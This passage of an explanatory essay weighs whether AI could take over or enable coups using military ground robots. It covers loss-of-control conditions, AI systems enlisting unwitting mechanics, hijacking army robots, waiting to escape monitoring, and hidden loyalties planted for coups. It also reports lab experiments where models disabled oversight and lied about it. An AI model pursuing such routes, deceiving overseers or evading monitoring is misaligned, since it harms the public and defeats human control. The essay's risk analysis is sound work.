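Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these to get about 5%. Six premises with a probability of 61% each would give the same result, so a conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Both estimates are personal judgements, and moderate changes to several of the probabilities would change the result a great deal.

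Ground robots matter mainly to the fifth premise. An AI system could steal money or shut down a power station without them, but it would need something that can do physical work to hold land, repair machines and build new computers.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* leaves much of that physical work vague. It mentions robots, factories and weapons but not who would unload the trucks or replace a worn bearing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also says that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps to catastrophe.

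Dubber and Lazar think the more likely danger is in computer networks. Unlike a rogue robot, a program can copy itself and attack again without fuel or ammunition. They worry about military programs that could plan and carry out cyberattacks on electricity, fuel and water supplies, and argue that these could become catastrophic well before AI surpasses humans in general ability. If they are right, making ground robots less independent would not prevent an AI system from doing enormous harm.

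### How close are today's systems?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control. An AI system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so.

The software on current ground robots seems far from meeting the first condition. A program that follows ruts and avoids fallen trees has no evident way to deceive its crew or make a long-term plan. It may fail to follow orders because of a mistake or a broken link, which is the kind of accident Scharre describes. Tencore's planned AI KIT, with room for larger models, could narrow this gap, but more memory alone doesn't give software these abilities.

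A general-purpose AI system that managed a whole fleet would be more worrying. In the report, a system's opportunity depends on how critical its surroundings are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Software on a single supply robot can steer one vehicle, but software that assigned missions to thousands of robots, ordered their spare parts and installed their updates could affect all of them, even if none could drive or recharge without help.

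The report concluded in February 2026 that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", partly because AI agents still failed at long tasks. That reason has since weakened. According to the report, the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate it would have grown 2.7-fold between February and December. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. There is much less evidence of similar progress in the physical work of maintaining a robot fleet.

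There is also some evidence on the second condition, a harmful tendency. In laboratory experiments, AI models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about doing so. It is unclear how well these results predict how AI systems would behave outside a laboratory. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of a severe loss of control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists methods for assessing the risk as a subject that needs research.

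### Acting through people, or waiting

The most practical objection to the idea of a robot takeover is that the robots are too fragile and depend too much on people. A Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and aerial drones, but Ryan notes that the vehicles needed human operators. In the larger Ukrainian offensive of autumn 2026, robots cleared obstacles, carried supplies and fired weapons, supporting infantry rather than replacing it. The problems RAND describes with rough terrain and weak links would affect a hostile AI system as much as an army.

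This is a strong argument against a takeover by today's robots alone. It is weaker if an AI system gets people to help, because people are a safeguard only if they know what they are helping with and can refuse. A mechanic who gets an ordinary work order and is paid as usual has no reason to refuse to repair a robot. An AI system could also hijack an army's robots, which the army would keep charging and repairing until somebody noticed.

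An AI system would find it harder to get help in secret as its operation grew. One unexplained warehouse may attract no attention, but thousands of robots need batteries, motors and ammunition, and suppliers, banks and neighbours might become suspicious. After an open attack, most people who had been helping unwittingly would presumably stop, and the system would have to rely on its stockpiles, willing allies or threats.

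Another reply is that an AI system could wait before attempting a takeover. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to give AI systems more and more control over factories, vehicles and weapons because it is profitable. An attempt would be much easier if machines already mined the materials, made the parts and repaired one another. So even if an attempt would fail now because robots are fragile, a later one might succeed.

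But waiting also carries risks for an AI system. Developers regularly replace their models, so a system that waited ten years might no longer be running. People could also discover its goals or get better at monitoring it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since revolutions also have warning signs and can still spread quickly once people see a chance of success.

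This disagreement depends on the goals and patience of AI systems that may not exist yet, so evidence about ground robots can't settle it. Such evidence can show whether the physical obstacles are disappearing. Self-charging alone is a weak sign that they are, since robotic vacuum cleaners have done it for years. A much stronger sign would be a fleet that diagnosed its own faults, made its own spare parts and fitted them without a mechanic.

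### Robots that obey a small group

Military robots could be used in a coup while remaining under human control. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators have needed soldiers to use force and officials to run the government, and these people can refuse. The paper argues that AI could remove this check by replacing them.

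"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly commission AI systems, including military robots, that obey the leader above the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that stays hidden until the coup. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

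Needing fewer people would also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person asked to take part has a 5% chance of warning the authorities, independently of the others:

chance that nobody gives a warning = 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of people asked

A plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 10 has a 60% chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, so both chances would be higher, but a smaller group would still have a big advantage.

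Today's gun robots only slightly reduce the number of people needed for an attack. Anyone who helps run a robot like the Droid could refuse to help attack their own parliament, and the operator could choose not to fire. Self-charging removes part of the service crew's work, probably the part least likely to make someone question the robot's purpose. Letting one operator control many robots, or removing human approval for each shot, would take away far more chances to refuse.

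Endurance may hardly matter during the coup itself. Plotters who need to hold a broadcasting station and a few ministries for two days could manage with charged batteries and some spares. The robots would have trouble with stairs, and loyal army units could attack them with drones.

Self-charging would be more useful to the plotters once they had taken power. A new government could use robots to guard buildings, enforce curfews and watch streets for years. It would own the power grid, workshops and factories, so it could provide almost everything the robots need. Robot losses would also be closer to peacetime levels. A runaway robot would stop because it depends on supplies, but that dependence is little protection against robots the government keeps supplied. The people who run the power stations and repair shops could still go on strike.

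*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends the point about refusal to cover war between states. It argues that military competition will push commanders to replace people with faster and cheaper AI, and raises the question of whether AI weapons could allow the kind of human disobedience that helped to prevent nuclear war. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a false alarm. The paper suggests that rival countries might each benefit from insisting that the other keep humans in control.

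Building robots to refuse unlawful orders would be hard. The software would have to recognise such orders, and whoever controlled its updates could change how it responded to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI systems refuse to assist with coups and that auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. Both measures depend on the auditors seeing the same software that the robots actually run.

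An army could also split control of its robots among separate commands, with one holding the ammunition, another running the charging stations and a third approving attacks, so that no commander could use the whole force alone. This arrangement would slow the army's response to an invasion, and a wartime government would be under strong pressure to abandon it.
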